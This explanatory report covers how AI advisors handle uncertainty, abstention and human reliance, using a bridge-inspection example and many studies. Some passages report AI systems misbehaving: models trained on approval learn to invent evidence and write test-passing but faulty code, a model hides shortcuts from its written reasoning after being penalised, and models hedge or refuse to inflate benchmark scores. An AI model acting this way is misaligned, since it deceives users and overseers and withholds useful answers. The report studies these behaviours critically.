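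### When training teaches persuasion

In all of these methods, the developer knows the right answer, so the model gets less reward for a convincing wrong one. Developers also train models on human approval. People compare answers, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. If they can't check the answers, they approve of a convincing wrong answer as much as a convincing right one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were right. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming.

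The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers about the texts. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the tests people were likely to try but failed others. Nobody had asked for this behavior, but training made it more common because it earned approval from people who were short of time.

A bridge company could easily make the same mistake by asking officials to rate each report on the evening they receive it. Officials would probably rate a vivid description of the crack above a warning that the sensor might be loose. If they rated the reports after the engineer's inspection, they would at least know which one was right, but this would not help with bridges that nobody inspects.

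A developer can also do harm by penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. It also discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, which might have looked like an improvement. Google gives this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise written reasoning.

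The same could happen with doubts. When Arora and colleagues' model writes that it isn't confident, a developer can see that it is close to guessing. If the developer penalised such sentences for sounding unprofessional, the model might stop writing them but keep guessing. It is safer to base rewards and penalties on what the model tells the user, such as its answer and stated confidence, and not on the reasoning behind them.

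### Whether the training carries over

All the rewards that discourage convincing errors require known answers, but the official needs help with questions that nobody can answer yet. The developer has to hope that an advisor trained on questions with known answers will behave the same way on the official's questions.

For the bridge, the developer could use past inspections as the known answers, but engineers don't inspect bridges at random. Suppose that 40% of inspected girders with a certain strain reading were cracked, because engineers mostly inspected bridges that also had visible rust. Among uninspected girders with the same reading, only 10% might be cracked. If the advisor sees only the strain readings, it will learn to estimate a 40% chance of a crack for both groups. That estimate will match the developer's inspection records but will be too high for the uninspected girders, which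 are on most of the bridges the advisor monitors.

Several experiments have tested whether good habits carry over to new subjects. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on mathematics and then tested them on other questions, including science, trivia and questions that required several steps of reasoning. Their method adds to the Brier-score reward by asking the model how confident it is in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is wrong, the model loses more reward for having been sure of its reasoning. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

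| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 42 points | 34 points | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Reward for right answers only | 32 points | 48 points | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Brier-score reward | 16 points | 22 points | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 15 points | 17 points | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Training the model on mathematics and rewarding only right answers increased this gap on other subjects. Both methods that rewarded honest confidence reduced it, so some of what the model learned about confidence carried over to those subjects.

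The model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones carried over less well. Its AUROC with RL-ARC fell from 0.83 on mathematics to 0.69 on other subjects, not much above the 0.65 it had before any of this training. For the older Qwen2.5-7B, the figure on other subjects was 0.54, close to chance. A model like that may have learned to lower its confidence on unfamiliar subjects in general without learning which of its answers to doubt, in which case it would tell the official "60%" for both sound and cracked bridges.

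The habit of declining also carried over to other subjects to some extent. Arora and colleagues gave their mathematics-trained model questions from AbstentionBench, a set that includes unanswerable questions on topics such as history and medicine. They scored the model from 0 to 1, where a high score means that it declined the questions it should and few others. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.68 as they instructed it to be more cautious. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions scored 0.59. Similarly, models trained on trivia with LACIE became more truthful on a separate test about common misconceptions.

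These tests show that training can carry over from one subject to another. They can't show whether it carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check, because the researchers had to know which answers were right or which questions had no answer. Many AbstentionBench questions also lack information or have a false premise, and a model may learn to recognise these flaws from the wording. The official's question is clear and has a definite answer, but that answer depends on a crack hidden under the deck.

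Research on models' broader conduct gives some reason for hope. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved a model's score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

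Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, gives a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training generalized much better than others.

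If that result applies to advice about bridges, training an advisor on thousands of strain readings with known answers may make it honest mainly about strain readings. A developer might do better to also include many other kinds of advice, along with explanations of why someone who can't check an answer needs to know how doubtful it is. Nobody has yet shown that this would make an advisor honest about a girder that no engineer will inspect.

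## Testing whether an advisor acts this way

To test how an advisor treats people who cannot check its advice, testers need questions that they can answer but the participants cannot. For a bridge advisor, they could use past alarms where engineers later inspected the girder. The participants see only what the official saw that evening, and the testers deliberately make some of the advice wrong.

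Testers can write the errors themselves, as in the heart-sound experiment, which lets them control how many there are. Cohen and colleagues left the AI systems' answers unchanged and picked questions so that each participant saw six right answers and four wrong ones. Using real errors is usually better, because users will meet errors like them. A tester inventing errors might write an alarm for the wrong bridge, which the official would notice, and never think of a loose sensor whose readings look like a crack. Either way, testers should tell participants afterwards which advice was wrong.

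### Sandwiching

Machine-learning researchers call one version of this test sandwiching, because the model knows more about the task than the non-experts who use it and less than the experts who judge the results. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, proposed the idea in 2021. The non-experts work with the model but may not consult the experts. If they do as well as the experts would have, their way of working with the model has made up for what they don't know.

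In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with multiple-choice questions. People who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either they or the model did alone. However, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what care to seek. They did worse than the models did alone and no better than people who used their usual sources, which testing only the models would not have shown.

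In the bridge example, town officials would decide with the advisor's help, and engineers would judge their decisions. This test works only while engineers know more than the advisor. If the advisor overtakes them, testers will have to rely on physical evidence, such as what a crew finds when it cuts a girder open.

### Scoring stated confidence

Testers can score an advisor's confidence without any users. To measure calibration error, they sort its answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

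calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose the advisor gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and gives another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 35 right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points in both groups, so the calibration error is 10 points. The advisor's average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%, so a tester who compared only those would find no error.

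Another measure shows how many errors an advisor could avoid by declining its least confident answers. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With five bridges, the trade-off might look like this:

| Least confident answer given | Was that answer right? | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | Yes | 40% | 0% |
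| 80% | No | 60% | 33% |
| 70% | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | No | 100% | 40% |

Researchers summarise such a table by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which here is roughly the average risk, 0.20. A lower area is better. The area depends only on how the answers rank by stated confidence, so it would be the same if the advisor had stated confidences between 99.1% and 99.5% for all five, in the same order.

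Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score that also punishes such overconfidence. It starts from the reward described earlier, in which a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The advisor answers whenever its stated confidence, *s*, is at least *t*. Averaging over every value of *t* from 0 to 1 gives

score for a right answer = *s*

score for a wrong answer = *s* + ln(1 − *s*)

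If the advisor is really right 80% of the time, it does best by stating 80%:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −0.81 | 0.48 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 | 0.07 |

An advisor that always declined would score 0. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested scored below 0. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error (68.1 and 68.8 points) and area under the curve, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers with close to 100% confidence. When the researchers asked Llama for three possible answers with a probability for each, its score rose to −0.25.

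These models are now old, but the comparison shows how two standard measures can both miss an advisor's most dangerous errors. The score is also poorly suited to the bridge decision because it gives every value of *t* equal weight, while the official is concerned with particular losses. Wu and colleagues let testers change the weights, but still assume that whoever reads the confidence figure will act on it exactly, which real readers often don't do.

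### Two hundred decisions

To measure what readers do, testers can use the two rates that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) defined in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. This is the 2023 method described earlier, which leaves out cases where a participant's first decision already matched the advice:

relative AI reliance = right switches / cases where the person started wrong and the advice was right

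relative self-reliance = right refusals to switch / cases where the person started right and the advice was wrong

Suppose officials make 200 yes-or-no decisions about bridges. The advice is right in 160. The officials start wrong in 60 of these and switch in 48. The advice is wrong in the other 40. The officials start right in 25 of these and hold firm in 10. When they and the advisor agree, they keep their answer. The testers then repeat the experiment with a warning on every report that the AI may be mistaken:

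| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, started right | 100 of 100 end right | 100 of 100 end right |
| Advice right, started wrong | 48 of 60 end right | 36 of 60 end right |
| Advice wrong, started right | 10 of 25 end right | 15 of 25 end right |
| Advice wrong, started wrong | 0 of 15 end right | 0 of 15 end right |
| Final accuracy | 79% | 75.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 60% |
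| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 60% |

The officials would have been right 62.5% of the time on their own, and the advisor was right 80%. A tester who measured only overreliance would recommend the warning because it prevents five cases of overreliance, but would miss the 12 cases of underreliance it causes.

The warning also doesn't help the officials tell which advice to doubt. Without the warning, when they disagree with the advisor, they follow 80% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. With it, they follow 60% and 40%, so both fall by 20 points.

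*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed out important features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1 to 25% compared with no explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment had a better result. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and half of them saw the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. Highlighting these words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% and 69%). The increase was barely statistically significant, and people were no more accurate with the AI's help than they had been alone.

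A combined measure of reliance can hide which kind of reliance changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected about as much of the wrong advice with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the gain is not evidence that they got better at spotting errors.

### Following too often, or at the wrong times

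Without the warning, the officials did slightly worse than if they had always followed the advisor, which suggests they followed it too little. Yet they made more errors by following wrong advice (15) than by rejecting right advice (12). Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and resolve it by separating how often people follow an advisor from how well they choose when to follow it.

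One test compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it as well as possible. If that information always revealed who was right, the ideal decision-maker would settle all 85 disagreements between the officials and the advisor correctly and make 185 right decisions in total. The officials followed the advisor in 63 of the 85. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the advisor exactly 63 times would accept its 60 right recommendations and three wrong ones, and make 182 right decisions, compared with the officials' 158.

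| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 185 | 185 |
| Best possible when following this often | 182 | 171 |
| What the officials achieved | 158 | 151 |
| Lost by following too often or too rarely | 3 | 14 |
| Lost by following at the wrong times | 24 | 20 |

Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the most an ideal decision-maker could gain over always following the advisor or never following it, whichever is better. Here that gain is 25 decisions. Without the warning, the officials followed the advisor about as often as they should have, but at the wrong times. A way to tell good advice from bad, such as a sensor they could inspect, would have been a better remedy than a warning.

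In both versions, the officials got about seven more disagreements right than if they had followed the same number of recommendations at random, so the fall in discrimination loss from 24 to 20 doesn't mean that the warning helped them choose which ones to follow. The figure of 185 is too high, because the officials may not be able to see anything that reveals who is right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a lower estimate, in which the ideal decision-maker uses one rule for each group of similar cases.

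Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, on law-school entrance questions, the original researchers had suggested that explanations failed because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often but lost little by doing so. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their opinions as well. That experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone, however good the explanations were.

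### Current results on declining to answer

Many tests score only the model. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. For example, someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at declining. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science.

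*TIAR* (2026), which trains models to decline, explains the benchmark's main measures. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, and precision is the share of its refusals that are justified. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* and Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* list results from May 2026 for two parts of the benchmark. One asks about facts that may have changed since the model's training, and the other contains mathematics problems, some of them impossible to solve:

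| Model | Recall, changing facts | Precision, changing facts | Recall, mathematics | Answerable mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.4% | 62.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.7% | 76.9% | 67.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 19.6% | 100% | 62.3% | 95.7% |

All three models solved nearly every problem that had an answer, but also tried to answer about a third of those that had none.

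Newer tests use pairs of cases so that a model cannot do well by always answering or always declining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version where an AI agent should act and one where it should stop. In July 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5% on the pairs. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly in 91.7% of the tasks where it should act but stopped in only 43.6% of those where it should stop. Models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they were only looking up information.

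In October 2026, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the right answer among the options. Removing the right answer made the models only 5 percentage points more likely to decline to answer. One model declined 63% of the questions even when the right answer was included. A high rate of declining can therefore reflect a general habit that has little to do with whether the model can answer.

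Scores on factual questions have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33 in March 2026. By autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, which implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly and declined about 10%.

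With this scoring, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The official is right 70% of the time without advice, so an advisor tuned to this test would speak too often.

### Current results on health advice

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, uses realistic conversations and physician-written criteria. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the criteria cover accuracy, communication and whether the model sends people to get care when it should, among other things. A harder version, HealthBench Professional, covers tasks that clinicians bring to AI systems. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that in about a third of its examples, physicians were trying to make the model fail. The best system, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, outscored specialists who wrote their own answers with unlimited time and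 web access.

Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* lists that system at 59 points, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own and 47 for Claude Opus 4.7. A medical system called MDIA had reached 62.7 by late May 2026. An OpenAI model grades the answers, which is reason for some caution about OpenAI's lead. The scoring deducts points for long answers so that a model can't raise its score just by mentioning everything.

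No patient reads these answers or acts on them. A model could earn points for recommending urgent care in its fifth paragraph, even if a frightened parent would have stopped reading at the second. Bean and colleagues' experiment showed that good answers from a model don't guarantee good decisions by the people who read them.

NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* suggests that testers ask what would happen if the user followed the advice. It comes from researchers who study advice on computer security and on abuse that involves technology. Suppose a woman asks how to remove tracking software from her phone. The instructions may be accurate, but removing the software could alert the partner who installed it or destroy evidence she needs. An expert who checks only the instructions would give them a perfect score. Similarly, an engineer might approve the advisor's order to close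 the bridge without noticing that an ambulance station is on the far side.

### How a test can mislead

A common mistake in tests with participants is to ask people whether they trust the advisor instead of recording what they decide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a trust questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed AI advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found AI search more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. They recommend recording what people do, such as whether they open a source or revise an answer. They also distinguish doubting an answer from checking it. The official, for example, could doubt the alarm and still not know whom to call.

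Participants usually have little at stake. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 euro cents for each right answer, while the official could be responsible for a collapse. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people accept wrong advice less often when a right answer is worth more to them, so a test with low stakes may exaggerate overreliance. But the junior clinicians in the study Ashoo described caught no more errors when the stakes were higher, so testers can't assume that real users will be more careful.

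Feedback during a test can make an advisor look safer than it is. If participants learn after every case whether the advice was right, they may notice that the advisor does badly on old concrete bridges and start to doubt its advice on them. The official may not find this out for years. Testers should withhold feedback until the end of the test unless real users get it promptly.

The share of wrong advice in a test can also change its result. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was right 86% of the time, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong in half the cases, which gave them more errors to study. If the testers of the blanket warning had done the same, and the officials had relied on right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, final accuracy would have been 58.75% without the warning and 61.25% with it, so the warning would have looked helpful. At those rates, it helps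 only if the advisor is right less than 62.5% of the time, which is how often the officials are right alone. Testers can include extra errors, but they should then weight the results to match the advisor's real error rate.

An advisor can also score well by hedging. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as declining if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, and they concentrate on recall because the models they tested rarely declined without good reason. An advisor that added "but I may be wrong" to every reply could reach 100% recall. Its precision would be poor, but a reader who saw only recall would not know. Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The model probably achieves this by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know, and it is not among the leaders in correct answers.

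### A minimal test for the bridge advisor

The state highway department has already tried the advisor on 400 inspected bridges. It could add a small test with officials:

1. Score the advisor alone. Use the Brier score for its stated chance of a crack, and report calibration error, missed cracks and false warnings separately.

2. Show the advisor 40 bridges twice, once with complete readings and once with a faulty sensor that makes a sound judgment impossible. Count a pair as a success only if it gives the right recommendation for the complete version and declines the other.

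3. Recruit 100 officials from towns with no engineer. Give half of them, chosen at random, the advisor's bare recommendation. Give the others its full response, including its doubts, the checks they can make and whom to call.

4. Ask each official to decide about ten bridges, first alone and then with the advice, which is wrong for two of them. Take the wrong advice from the advisor's real errors where possible. The department's test produced 27 false warnings but only two missed cracks, so the testers will need more misses, perhaps from earlier versions of the advisor.

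5. Let the officials open photographs and maintenance logs, or pay to telephone an engineer, whom a tester can play using the real inspection report. Pay a bonus that shrinks with the loss from each decision, and don't reveal any results until the end.

6. Report both reliance rates, how often officials checked something or called the engineer, and the average loss. Use the losses the official gave for each mistake, add the cost of any calls, and weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in practice.

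Before the test, the department should decide what result would count as success. For example, it might approve the full response only if it leads to a lower average loss than the bare recommendation and does not leave more cracked bridges open. Each group will make 100 decisions after wrong advice, so if the rates at which the groups accept that advice differ by less than about 14 percentage points, the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger test could also include a group that sees the advice immediately, as the real official did.
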